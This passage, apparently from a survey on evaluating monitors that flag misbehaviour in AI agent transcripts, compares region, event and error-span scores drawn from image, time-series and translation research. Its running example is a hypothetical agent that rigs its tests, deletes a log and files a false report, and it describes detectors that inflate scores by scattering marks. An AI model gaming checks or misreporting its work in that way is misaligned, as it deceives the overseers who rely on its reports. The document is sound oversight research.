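The figures are averages, so F1 cannot be calculated exactly from recall and precision. On ISLES, the three Dice scores are within about one point of each other, while F1 ranges from 0.368 to 0.624. UnionCE has the lowest Dice and the highest F1.

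The collapse on BraTS is partly due to the labels. Bouteille and colleagues suggest that many BraTS scans contain one large tumour surrounded by tiny specks that are annotation artefacts. With equal weighting, a missed speck is penalised as heavily as a missed tumour, so the program learned to scatter small marks around the tumour. On the other four sets of scans, precision either rose or fell by less than a point. A region score for transcripts would have the same weakness if annotators left stray labels of a few tokens.

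On BraTS, CC-Dice rose from 0.418 to 0.444 while precision fell sharply. Its penalty for a false mark depends on the size of the nearest offence. Suppose a monitor marks all three offences in the constructed transcript exactly and adds ten false marks of 50 tokens each. CC-Dice falls by less than 0.01 if the false marks all lie nearest the rigged tests, but by 0.27 if they all lie nearest the deleted log. Either way, the reviewer has ten false alarms to dismiss, so a scorer who uses CC-Dice should also report precision over regions.

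Like token-level recall, PRO and CC-Dice are undefined on a clean transcript. Bouteille and colleagues (2026) leave scans without lesions out of F1 and count the false marks on them separately. In AutoPET, 573 of the 1,611 scans have no lesions. The standard version of their main program made 5.1 false marks per scan without lesions, the version based on CC-Dice made 10.6, and UnionCE made 3.2. A count of false marks is also easier for a reviewer to interpret than a share of innocent tokens, and it can serve as one axis of a curve.

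A high region score can also coexist with poor detection. In *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026) told programs to inspect one named part of an object and ignore the rest. The programs should have passed objects with defects only in other parts as normal, but adding such objects lowered the AUC for whole images from 0.903 to 0.663. AUPRO could not reflect this failure because the researchers computed it only on images with a defect in the named part.

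### The matching threshold

Any score that counts matched regions depends on how much overlap a match requires, so a trivial change can alter the score substantially, as with Monitor B's extra token. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) likewise criticises PQ as unstable around its threshold.

Kundu and colleagues checked how much the threshold matters by scoring their twelve versions at three values. They used Dice instead of IoU to decide matches, so their strictest threshold, a Dice of 0.5, corresponds to an IoU of 0.33. As the threshold rose from almost zero to 0.25 and then 0.5, the standard version's F1 over regions fell from 0.598 to 0.562 and 0.494. The ranking changed far less than the scores. One version came first on PQ at all three thresholds, and the version with the best Dice stayed behind the standard one each time.

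Großkopf and colleagues average PQ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so they don't have to choose one. On the constructed transcript, A scores 0.50, B 0.75 and C about 0.001, and B's score barely changes if it marks one more token. The average still rewards silence, because B's score would rise to 0.80 if it dropped its mark on the rigged tests.

A low threshold has an advantage for transcripts because a small shift greatly lowers a short span's IoU. At a threshold of 0.5, a 20-token mark that starts 10 tokens late would count as both a miss and a false alarm. Bouteille and colleagues use 0.1 in their 2026 paper. Below 0.5, however, several marks may qualify for the same span, so the scorer needs a rule to choose among them. One-to-one matching uses each mark and each span at most once. It picks the set of pairs with the highest total IoU or, in the 2026 paper, the largest number of pairs.

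### Fragments, merged marks and divided labels

One-to-one matching heavily penalises a monitor that marks one offence in several pieces. If the monitor marks five commands within one offending span and skips the program output between them, at most one mark counts as correct and at least four count as false positives.

Großkopf and colleagues measured this effect on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They split each outline produced by a trained program with a probability of one half, and required an IoU above 0.1 for a match. Splitting lowered PQ from 64.8 to 41.6 under one-to-one matching, but only from 66.1 to 63.8 under many-to-one matching, which lets several marks share one region. The choice of rule changed PQ by less than two points on the unsplit outlines, so the rule matters mainly where marks are fragmented. Monitors that judge a transcript step by step probably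 fragment their marks often.

Many-to-one matching still requires each fragment to pass the threshold by itself. If a monitor covers almost all of the rigged tests with ten separate marks of equal length, each mark has an IoU of at most 0.1 and none qualifies. *FISBe* (2024), a benchmark for outlining long, thin structures, includes a similar case in which F1 is 0 and coverage is 1. Reporting PRO alongside F1 can reveal such cases. *Panoptica* (2023), a software package for scoring medical images, addresses the problem by starting from the best mark for each region and adding other overlapping marks only if the combined mark scores better.

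A merged mark, which runs across two offences, gets credit for only one of them under one-to-one matching. One-to-many matching credits both, but it compares the whole mark with each offence, so the IoU of each pair is low. Mun and colleagues instead divide the mark among the objects it overlaps. They assign each object the pixels that overlap it, then divide the remaining pixels in proportion to those overlaps. Monitor C marked everything, so it seems fair that this rule gives it an IoU of 0.05 on every offence, the same as its pooled IoU.

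Divided labels are a harder problem because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose an annotator labels the rigged tests as ten offences of 954 tokens each, one for each test the agent altered, which brings the transcript to twelve offending spans. Monitor A covers all ten rigged tests, so its PRO rises from 0.33 to 0.83. Monitor B covers both short spans and five of the ten tests, so its PRO falls from 0.83 to 0.58. A now beats B, although neither the agent's conduct nor the monitors' marks have changed. Dividing a label does not change a pooled score, because the same tokens are still labelled as offending.

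One-to-one matching does not solve the problem, because it would credit A's single long mark with only one of the ten new spans, for a recall of 1/12. When Großkopf and colleagues split COCO's labels rather than the program's outlines, PQ under one-to-one matching fell from 64.8 to 41.0. One-to-many matching helped only a little, with PQ falling from 64.7 to 45.9. The program still got credit for finding the objects, but the mean IoU of its matches dropped from 79.3 to 55.1.

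The scorer can instead define the unit of scoring before scoring any monitor, for example by merging labels that lie less than a set distance apart. Jaus and colleagues report that a 2023 contest on brain tumours did this by enlarging the labelled regions so that nearby ones merged. They object that experts must choose the distance, which makes results harder to compare across fields. That drawback seems acceptable for transcripts, because otherwise how much an episode counts would depend on each annotator's labelling habits.

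Weighting by severity offers another solution. Each episode k gets a weight wₖ, and the score is

Σₖ wₖrₖ / Σₖ wₖ,

where rₖ is the share of the episode that the monitor marked. If an annotator divides an episode into ten labels, the labels share its weight, and A and B keep their original scores of 0.33 and 0.83 when all episodes weigh the same. The weights can also reflect harm. If the deleted log counts three times as much as each of the other offences, A gets 0.20 and B gets 0.90. Monitor C still gets 1, so this score needs a charge for false marks as much as PRO does.

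None of the experiments above tests such weights. Samele and colleagues worked with industry experts to sort 14 kinds of defect into three levels of severity, but their AUPRO counts every defect equally. Weights would also give developers and annotators another thing to disagree about, so anyone who uses them should publish the equal-weight score as well.

### Limits on the false-positive rate

AUPRO needs no matching rule, but it depends on its limit. The usual limit is 0.30, because marks beyond it no longer outline anything meaningful. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (George, Mihaylova and Anderson, 2025) is one paper that uses it. In the constructed transcript, a limit of 0.30 admits thresholds at which a monitor marks up to 57,000 innocent tokens, nearly six times the combined length of the offences. *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset* strongly discourages high limits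 when defects are very small compared with the image, and the offences in most transcripts would be similarly small.

A generous limit can make weak programs look strong. Bertoldo and colleagues show a program that achieved an AUPRO of 96.7% on photographs of pills, yet gave parts of a flawless pill higher suspicion scores than the defect in a damaged one.

Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, scored the same outputs at two limits on MVTec AD 2, a difficult set of photographs of industrial products. The program's AUPRO was 54.86 at a limit of 0.30 and 26.67 at 0.05, so a reader who compared two papers without checking their limits could mistake a change of limit for a large difference in skill. Only two of seven settings of the program changed places in the average ranking, and the gap between the best and the worst grew from 5.38 points to 9.56 at the stricter limit.

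Results for single categories were less stable. One component of the program raised AUPRO on photographs of rice by 13.92 points at a limit of 0.05 but lowered it by 1.77 points at 0.30. A developer who cares about one kind of misbehaviour could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a design choice from the same outputs, depending on the limit.

Bertoldo and colleagues propose a much stricter range, where the program marks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 pixels of defect-free images. On a clean transcript of 200,000 tokens, that range would allow 2 to 20 marked tokens, often less than a single command, while a limit of 0.05 would allow 10,000.

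## Formal tests of scores for events in a sequence

The pixels of an image have no order in time, so none of the image scores increases for finding an offence early. A transcript is more like a time series, a sequence of measurements from a machine, a patient or a website. Researchers who look for faults in time series label the faulty intervals, which they call events. Like offending spans, events are usually short compared with the whole sequence, and operators often want to know about them soon after they start. Most of this work concerns machines, not agents, so the detectors' scores are a poor guide to how transcript monitors will perform, but results about the scoring formulas apply wherever the labels have the same form.

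### Point adjustment

For years the standard score in this field was F1 after point adjustment. *Merlion* (2021), which describes a software library, traces it to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues. If the detector marked at least one point in an event, the scorer changes the detector's answer to cover the whole event. The scorer leaves false marks outside the events unchanged, then computes precision, recall and F1 from the changed answer. The reasoning, as Sørbø and Ruocco explain in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that an operator who gets one alert inside an event will look at the data and find the rest.

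Suppose a monitor marks only one token, inside the 9,540-token span of rigged tests. It has 1 true positive and 9,999 false negatives, so its F1 is 2/10,001, or 0.0002. Point adjustment counts all 9,540 tokens in the span as true positives, which leaves 460 false negatives. F1 rises to 19,080/19,540, or 0.976, the same score Monitor A gets for marking the entire span. Marking one token in each of the two short offences instead would give an adjusted F1 of only 0.088, because the adjusted score still weights events by length.

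A monitor can score well without reading the transcript. If it marks each token at random with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the rigged tests altogether. It will also produce about 190 false positives, but these have little effect next to 9,540 true positives. Its adjusted F1 is about 0.97, against 0.002 without adjustment. Sørbø and Ruocco locate the flaw in the precision term. One alert inside an event may justify full recall, but if half the alerts were false, precision should still be 0.5.

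Sarfraz and colleagues compared random marks with seven published detectors on data from two water-system test beds (SWaT and WADI) and a set of computer servers (SMD). They chose each method's threshold using the test data, as the published work had done.

| Data | Random marks, adjusted F1 | Best published detector, adjusted F1 | Random marks, plain F1 | Best published detector, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
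| SWaT | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.218 | 0.810 |
| WADI, 127 sensors | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.101 | 0.347 |
| SMD | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.080 | 0.526 |

Event length explains much of this. Random marks got an adjusted score of 0.151 on a blood-pressure recording with 12 anomalous points and 0.941 on one with 111. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024) report in *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* that a single event accounts for around 65% of all anomalous time steps in SWaT, so one lucky hit in that event earns most of the recall. Sørbø and Ruocco note that the events in the paper that introduced point adjustment were much shorter than those in some of the data sets to which others later applied it.

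*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still lists adjusted F1 among three widely adopted scores but warns that it can overestimate performance. It also reports a corrected version, PA%K, which adjusts an event only if the detector marked at least K% of it, with the result averaged over all values of K. At K = 20, the score of the monitor that marked one token falls back to 0.0002.

### Scores that count events

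The composite F-score separates two questions that point adjustment conflates, whether the flagged points are correct and whether each event was detected. It is the harmonic mean of precision over single points and recall over events, where any overlap counts as detecting the event. Monitor A scores 0.50, Monitor B 1.00 and Monitor C 0.095, and the random monitor should score no more than about 0.1.

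A detector can still inflate its score. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, describe one that covers a single easy event and scatters tiny marks over everything else. Monitor A could add 954 single-token marks, evenly spaced about 200 tokens apart, and be certain to hit the 400-token false report. Its precision would still be 0.91 and its composite score would rise from 0.50 to at least 0.77, but the reviewer would have to dismiss about 950 false alarms.

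Range-based precision and recall judge each interval on four aspects: existence (whether any mark touches the event), size (how much of it the marks cover), position (which part they cover) and cardinality (how many separate marks they consist of). An event's credit is

αE + (1 − α)γ(n)O,

where E is 1 if any mark touches the event and 0 otherwise, O is the covered share, weighted by position if the scorer wishes, and γ(n) shrinks as the number of marks n grows. The scorer chooses α between 0 and 1. Recall averages this credit over events. Precision swaps the roles and averages, over the detector's marks, the share of each mark that is offending. Sarfraz and colleagues set α to 0, ignore position, and use γ(n) = ((L − 1)/L)ⁿ⁻¹ for an interval of length L. Without the γ term, this recall is the per-region overlap that defect researchers use.

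Time-series-aware scores drop position and cardinality. They require the detector to cover a minimum share of an event before it counts, and they give declining credit for marks just after the labelled end, since labellers often can't tell when a fault is over. An enhanced version also requires a minimum share of each mark to be offending. If that minimum is one half, Monitor C's single mark gets no credit. The enhanced version weights intervals by the square root of their length, a compromise between counting points and counting events. The rigged tests would then count 12.6 times as much as the deleted log, compared with 159 times as much when counting points and the same amount when counting events. Applying these weights to recall on the constructed transcript gives Monitor A 0.78 and Monitor B 0.61, which doesn't change their order.

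Affiliation scores, which Huet and colleagues propose, measure distance instead of overlap. Like CC-Dice, they divide the sequence into one zone per event. For each marked point, the scorer asks how likely it is that a random point in the zone would lie at least as far from the event. That probability is 1 for a mark inside the event. For a mark at distance d it is

1 − (L + 2d)/Z,

where L is the event's length and Z the zone's, as long as d is no greater than the distance from the event to the nearer border of its zone. Precision averages these probabilities over the marked points in a zone, and then over the zones that contain marks. Recall does the reverse: it starts from each point of the event and compares its distance to the nearest mark with the distance to a single random point. An event with no marks in its zone gets a recall of 0.

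### One short sequence, five scores

In a twelve-step sequence with the gold label `011110000100`, a four-step event is followed by a one-step event. One answer marks the long event exactly and misses the short one. Another marks one step of the long event and the step just after the short one. A third marks all twelve steps.

| Answer | Plain F1 | Adjusted F1 | Composite | Range-based F1 | Affiliation F1 |
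|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `011110000000` | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| `001000000010` | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| `111111111111` | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The second answer has 1 true positive, 1 false positive and 4 false negatives, so its plain F1 is 2/7. Adjustment raises the true positives to 4 and leaves 1 false negative, which gives an F1 of 8/10. For the composite score, half the marks are correct and half the events are found. Range-based recall is (1/4 + 0)/2, or 0.125, and range-based precision is 0.5.

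For affiliation, the border between the zones falls after step 7, so the short event's zone has five steps. The late mark lies half a step from the short event on average, so the event's precision is 1 − (1 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6, and its recall is 0.8. The long event has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.82. Averaging over both events gives a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.81.

Of the five scores, only affiliation F1 ranks the second answer first. It also ranks marking everything higher than finding an event exactly. This happens in longer sequences too. When events are rare, marking a whole zone gives a precision of about one half and a recall of 1, so an answer with no information gets an F1 of about 0.67. On the constructed transcript, Monitor C gets 0.67 and Monitor A only 0.50, although Monitor B leads with 0.99. Anyone who uses affiliation should look at precision separately, where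 one half is no better than chance.

### Detectors built to cheat

Huet and colleagues designed a detector to exploit scores that average over marks. It finds one easy event, splits its answer there into as many tiny marks as possible, and marks everything else. Each tiny mark has perfect precision, and there are enough of them to keep the average high despite the huge false marks. In the constructed transcript, a monitor could mark every other token inside the deleted log and every token outside it. It would have 29 perfect marks and two enormous ones, a range-based precision of at least 0.93, and an F1 of at least 0.77.

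On SWaT, this detector had a range-based F1 of 0.99, against 0.46 for the best real detector, and a time-series-aware F1 of 1.00, against 0.52. Its affiliation F1 was lower than the best real detector's, at 0.69 against 0.83. On a series of New York taxi passenger counts, however, its affiliation F1 was higher than that of the best of three real detectors, at 0.70 against 0.67. Huet and colleagues interpreted the low precision of both detectors as a sign that neither had located the events.

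Some scores are also easier to game by reporting the best of several runs. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) ran random detectors on six benchmarks and counted how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. Under affiliation F1, a single random run reached that level on at most 11% of series, but taking the best of three runs raised the figure to more than a quarter. Under PA%K and scores based on precision–recall curves, the rate barely changed with more runs, except on one benchmark. A developer who tries dozens of prompts for a monitor and reports the best test result benefits from chance in a similar way.

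The steadier scores apply to detectors that give every point a suspicion score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *No Scale Left Behind*, use one called VUS-PR, which averages over all thresholds and over a range of small tolerances around each event. *FourStat* (2026) counts an event as correctly ranked if at least one of its points scores higher than every normal region, which suits a monitor whose user reads from the top of a ranked list. The survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds no universally accepted standard and favours affiliation and VUS scores for long events.

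### Nine properties

Testing a score on examples can reveal flaws but cannot prove that it has none. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) therefore state nine properties that a score should have and prove which of 37 scores have them. They assume that the labels are correct, that someone acts on every alarm (an unbroken run of flagged steps), and that events are rare and do not overlap. Each property is defined by comparing two detector outputs that differ in one respect.

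| The score should | Plain F1 | Adjusted F1 | Composite | Range-based F1 | Affiliation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rise when the detector finds one more event | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2. Fall when it raises a further alarm in an event it has already found | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3. Fall when a false alarm grows by a step | no | no | no | no | no |
| 4. Rise when a normal stretch has fewer false alarms, whatever their length | no | no | no | no | no |
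| 5. Stay the same when false marks move within a normal stretch | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6. Fall when a clean stretch gets a one-step false alarm, even if the detector also covers more of an event | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 7. Rise when the detector covers more of an event without more alarms | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 8. Rise when the first alarm in an event comes earlier | no | no | no | no | no |
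| 9. Rise when a marked step moves earlier within an event | no | no | no | no | no |

None of the 37 scores has a majority of the nine properties. A "no" means at least one counterexample exists, which may be a tie. The verdicts come from Wagner and colleagues, except for the composite on property 6, where they answer "yes". Their counterexample against plain precision refutes this. With the gold label `000111111000`, the answer `000010000010` has a precision of 1/2. The answer `010111111010` adds a false alarm but has a precision of 3/4. Both find the only event, so the composite rises from 0.67 to 0.86 when it should fall.

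Four of their counterexamples show how plain F1 fails:

| Property | Gold label | Answer that should win | Answer that should lose | F1 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `000111111000` | `000111000000` | `000111011000` | 0.67, 0.91 |
| 4 | `000000111000` | `001100010000` | `010010010000` | 0.33, 0.33 |
| 6 | `000111111000` | `000000010010` | `010001111010` | 0.25, 0.67 |
| 8 | `000111111000` | `000110000000` | `000000011000` | 0.50, 0.50 |

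A test's "right" answer may be wrong for some users. In the example for property 6, the winner marks one step of the event and raises one false alarm, while the loser marks four steps and raises two. An operator who shuts down a chemical plant at every alarm would agree with the verdict, but a reviewer who can dismiss a false alarm in ten seconds might not. Affiliation scores fail property 5 by design, because they are meant to give more credit to a near miss than to a distant one. A column of failures therefore shows how a score behaves under one set of demands, and Wagner and colleagues say that applications may relax or tighten the properties.

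### Two scores that have all nine

Wagner and colleagues then construct a score, LARM, that satisfies the whole list:

LARM = (1/K) Σₖ (1 + αₖ)/2^aₖ − Σⱼ (2nⱼ + βⱼ).

The first sum runs over the events that the detector found, out of K in total. For event k, aₖ is the number of separate alarms, and αₖ is always below 1 and grows as the detector marks more of the event and marks it earlier. Each additional alarm in an event halves the credit for that event. The second sum runs over the normal stretches, where nⱼ is the number of false alarms and βⱼ is at most 1 and grows with their length. The credit for all the events together is always less than 2 points, so a single false alarm brings the detector's score below 0, which is the score for raising no alarms.

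Monitor A scores 0.33, Monitor B scores 1.00 and Monitor C scores about −11. When Wagner and colleagues applied LARM to 20 detectors on part of the SMD data, a detector that marked nothing ranked second, although it ranked last under plain F1.

Their second score, ALARM, is more tolerant. It adds a point for every event found and divides the penalty for false alarms by a tolerance t, so that each event found makes up for t false alarms. The default is 2. It penalises an alarm that starts before an event more than an unrelated false alarm, on the theory that an operator may already have dismissed it when the event begins. It penalises an alarm that runs past the end of an event less than an unrelated one. Monitors A, B and C get 2, 4 and −2. If Monitor B also raised ten false alarms of 50 tokens each, it would drop to −2, the same as Monitor C, which marked everything. With t = 5 it would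 get 1. The tolerance reflects how much a reviewer's time is worth, and it is better to make that a visible parameter than to hide it in a formula.

The default for α would be a poor choice for tokens because it gives the first step of an event half of the available weight, the second a quarter, and so on. A monitor that starts one token late on the rigged tests would get a LARM credit of 0.75 for them instead of 1.00, and one that starts ten tokens late would get 0.50, though no reviewer would notice the difference. Splitting a mark would lower the credit even more, and five separate marks on five commands within one offence would earn at most 0.06.

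### Distance and order in a transcript

Sensors usually take readings at regular intervals, so ten steps late means the same thing anywhere in the series. Steps in a transcript vary widely in length. One may be a command of eight tokens and the next a result of eight thousand, but a monitor that marks the step after the misbehaviour is one step late in either case. Huet and colleagues' method accepts unevenly spaced readings with timestamps, so a scorer could measure distance in seconds, but a slow test suite would then increase the measured distance, just as a long printout would if distance were measured in tokens.

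Nearness in the transcript is also weak evidence of relevance. Suppose each offence in the constructed transcript has a third of the innocent text in its zone, and a monitor marks an innocent passage 500 tokens from the deleted log. Affiliation precision for that passage is 1 − (60 + 1,000)/63,393, or 0.98, even though the passage may be part of an unrelated task. The tool result that proves the agent's report false may lie 100,000 tokens away and get almost no credit. The score also becomes more lenient as the amount of innocent text around an offence grows. Affiliation makes sense for transcripts only where a reviewer would read outwards from the mark.

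Two assumptions behind the nine properties are also doubtful. Offences can overlap, as when an agent deletes a log while rigging its tests. A further mark in the same offence is not always redundant, because one mark may show the act and the next may show the agent's stated reason for it.

### Credit for early detection

Time-series researchers reward early detection in several ways. A delay limit counts an event as found only if a mark falls within the event's first k steps. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) keeps point adjustment but gives less credit the later the detector finds the event. The Numenta benchmark score gives credit according to the position of the first mark in an event and subtracts points for every false mark. *Merlion* reports the mean time to detection beside the other scores. Sørbø and Ruocco compared such rules by sliding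 a five-step mark across a twenty-step event. The Numenta score changed only slightly as the mark moved, while the score with a two-step delay limit dropped abruptly.

They also distinguish live monitoring, where a late alarm may leave no time to fix the problem, from analysis after the fact, where it makes no practical difference whether a mark falls early or late inside an event. A monitor that reads a finished transcript is doing the second, so there is little reason to require properties 8 and 9 of its score.

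The properties matter for a live monitor, but they measure the wrong thing if the scorer looks only at the marked position. A detector that judges each reading as it arrives raises its alarm at the point it marks. A language model may read to message 71 before correctly marking message 25 as the start of the offence, so its warning comes 46 messages late. The scorer needs to record both the marked position and the message at which the monitor raised the flag, and should base any credit for speed on when the flag was raised. A natural unit for the delay is the number of actions the agent took between those two points, with the credit falling to zero once the harm is done.

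## Annotation studies of error spans in text

People who mark errors in text often disagree about where an error starts, where it ends, and whether it is an error at all, whereas Wagner and colleagues assumed correct labels when they tested scores for time series. Much of the evidence of this disagreement comes from machine translation, where human annotators mark faulty passages. They mark ordinary errors, not misbehaviour, and the texts are far shorter than transcripts, but the labels have the same form.

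### Marking and scoring translation errors

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest for programs that find translation errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two protocols its annotators followed. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each faulty span, names its category, such as punctuation, and grades it as minor or major. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator marks and grades spans without naming a category, then rates the whole translation from 0 to 100.

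The 2025 contest scored programs by character-level F1, which is token F1 with characters in place of tokens. A character that both the program and the annotator marked earns a credit of 1 if they gave it the same severity, and 0.5 if they did not. If C is the total credit, M the number of characters the program marked and G the number the annotator marked, then

F1 = 2C / (M + G).

This score equals ordinary F1 if the program gets every severity right, and half that if it gets every severity wrong. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out that although the rule penalises a wrong severity on a real error, it penalises inventing a minor error as much as inventing a major one.

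They also object that long errors outweigh short ones, although annotators grade severity without regard to length. The lengths vary widely. According to Lavie and colleagues, annotators often marked the whole segment as one error in languages with few resources, such as Maasai, but mostly small, isolated spans in English–Italian. Perrella and colleagues propose a score called MPP, for "match with partial overlap and partial credit". It uses one-to-one matching and computes

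precision = (1/N) Σ |mark ∩ span| / |mark|,

recall = (1/K) Σ |mark ∩ span| / |span|,

where the sums run over the pairs, N is the number of marks and K the number of labelled spans. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. On the constructed transcript, Monitor A gets 0.50, Monitor B 0.91 and Monitor C 0.08.

To test MPP, they added extra characters to both ends of each error span marked by four language models. A score that counts any overlap as a full match went up, so a program could improve its result by marking too much text. MPP went down, as it should. A score that requires exact boundaries fell almost to zero after a little padding, which seems too harsh when annotators disagree about boundaries.

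For this year's contest, WMT (2026) chose MPP as the primary score and added severity weights of 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one, so that an invented minor error is penalised less. The answer format also has a separate field for omissions, because text missing from a translation has no characters to mark. Transcripts have the same problem when an agent fails to tell its user about something. Unless the labels have such a field, annotators must attach the omission to some passage more or less arbitrarily.

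### Texts without errors

When a text has no errors, F1 is 0 if the program marks anything, however small, and by the usual convention 1 if it marks nothing. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, tested how much this matters. They took human annotations from the 2024 contest and added up to six invented errors to each, one at a time. Each addition makes the annotation worse, so a good score should fall every time.

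When the original annotation contained an error, F1 fell with every invented error added. On clean text, it fell for only 17.3% of the added errors, because under the convention the first one takes F1 from 1 to 0 and the other five cannot lower it further. A full series of six gives one fall in six, or 16.7%, and the actual figure is slightly higher because some series ended early.

Lyu and colleagues propose SoftF1, which fell for every added error. It gives each character a severity of 1 (major), 0.5 (minor) or 0 (no error). Let L be the length of the text, V the sum of the severities in the program's answer, W the sum in the gold label, and D the sum of the absolute differences between the two, character by character. Then

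SoftP = 1 − D/(L + V), SoftR = 1 − D/(L + W),

and SoftF1 is their harmonic mean.

The length L in both denominators prevents the collapse to 0, but it also means that mistakes in long texts barely change the score. On a clean transcript of 200,000 tokens, one false mark of 50 tokens lowers SoftF1 from 1 to 0.99975, and ten such marks lower it to 0.9975. On the constructed transcript, with every offence graded major, a monitor that marks nothing gets 0.951. One that finds the deleted log and the false report, but not the rigged tests, gets 0.953. SoftF1 in effect gives credit for leaving innocent text unmarked, and plain accuracy is ruled out for the same reason. SoftF1 also still ranks Monitor A (0.998) above Monitor B (0.977). Even on translations, SoftF1 scores are close together, ranging from 0.77 to 0.94 in the main comparison by Lyu and colleagues, while F1 ranges from 0.10 to 0.58.

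*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) counts marks instead. When one annotation is empty and the other has n marks, the score is 1/(1 + n). One false mark on a clean transcript gives 0.5 and ten give 0.09, whatever the transcript's length. This better reflects how many alarms a reviewer must dismiss, but a monitor that marks the whole transcript as a single span also gets 0.5. The number of false marks and their total length are therefore both worth reporting.

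### When most transcripts are clean

Perrella and colleagues found that between 18.9% and 77% of the translations in MQM test sets had no marked error. Among deployed agents the share of clean transcripts is probably higher still, and the convention for clean text then decides most of the average. Let b be the base rate, a the share of clean transcripts on which the monitor marks anything, and F its mean F1 on the transcripts that contain an offence. Its mean F1 over all transcripts is

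(1 − b)(1 − a) + bF.

If 1% of transcripts contain an offence, a monitor that never marks anything scores 0.99. A monitor that locates every offence exactly but marks something on 5% of clean transcripts scores 0.95.

Real systems show the same effect. When Perrella and colleagues deleted the language models' marks at random, the mean score per translation rose. In their ranking of 13 systems from the 2025 contest, the system with the highest mean MPP had a recall below 6%. Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect with XCOMET, a program trained to mark translation errors. Its mean F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.56 when they discarded every mark with less than maximum confidence. Part of that gain may reflect a real improvement, because XCOMET marks far more errors than people do.

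Perrella and colleagues recommend pooling the spans of all texts before computing precision and recall. Each span counts once, which avoids the length bias of pooling tokens. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain one offence each, and a monitor marks all ten exactly but also makes one false mark on each of 50 clean transcripts. Its pooled precision is 10/60 and its F1 is 0.29, while a monitor that never marks anything has an F1 of 0. Averaging F1 per transcript would wrongly rank the second monitor higher, at 0.99 against 0.95.

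The pooled score still depends on the base rate. If half of the 1,000 transcripts contained an offence, the same monitor would make about 25 false marks and its F1 would be 0.98. False alarms on clean transcripts therefore need a separate figure. WMT now runs a separate task in which programs only have to identify the error-free segments. Some programs decide whether a segment contains errors before they look for spans. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built one such program in *Rubric-as-Experts*. They also found that a language model given a longer list of error types found more errors but raised more false alarms.

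### How far annotators agree

In several WMT test sets, three people annotated each translation. Perrella and colleagues used one set of annotations as the gold label and scored the other two as if they came from programs. The figures are pooled MPP scores out of 100.

| Test set | Second annotator | Third annotator | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 31.1 |
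| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 40.0 |

Trained annotators following the same protocol agree this poorly on texts of a few sentences. The language models come close to the annotators in two of the four sets and do clearly worse on English–German.

Kasner and colleagues studied short texts that language models had written from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. Seven of the researchers marked errors in the same 12 texts, and their agreement with one another was a mean F1 of 0.444 and a gamma of 0.399. Gamma finds the best alignment between two sets of marks, measures how far the aligned marks differ in position and category, and corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The best language model, o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.330 and a gamma of 0.273 against crowdworkers'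 marks, which was about as good as the crowdworkers' agreement with each other. Propaganda techniques in news articles were harder to mark. Experts had a gamma of 0.31, and the best model had 0.16 against their labels. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

A model's marks can be correct even when they agree poorly with human marks. Kasner and colleagues checked 216 of the models' marks by hand and judged 49.5% of them correct, then checked 108 marks by crowdworkers and judged about 45% correct. The samples are small and cover different mixes of tasks, so the two percentages don't show that models are better annotators. Only 24% of the characters in the models' correct marks were also covered by human marks of the same category, or 51% if the category is ignored. If the human marks were used as the reference, about half of the text that the models correctly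 marked would therefore count as false positives, even ignoring category.

Annotators don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) asked two annotators to mark errors in the same translations again after a month. Character-level F1 between the two rounds was 71.9 for the Czech annotator and 55.5 for the German one, while XCOMET scored 38.7 for Czech and 30.5 for German. The evidence is weak because it covers only one talk and one annotator per language, but two different people would probably agree less than one person does with herself.

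These figures limit how precisely anyone can score a monitor. If annotators disagree by 40 tokens on where a span starts or ends, their labels cannot be used to tell which of two monitors is right when the monitors differ by only 10. A larger test set can still show which monitor is better overall because it averages out random disagreement, but it does not remove a bias that annotators share, such as always marking a command's output as part of the misbehaviour.

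However, a monitor can score above the level of human agreement. Suppose one annotator marks tokens 1 to 100 and another marks tokens 41 to 140. Their F1 with each other is 0.60, but a monitor that marks tokens 21 to 120 gets 0.80 against either of them. The monitor scores higher because its span lies between theirs, which doesn't show that it locates the error better than a person can.

### The same text in a longer input

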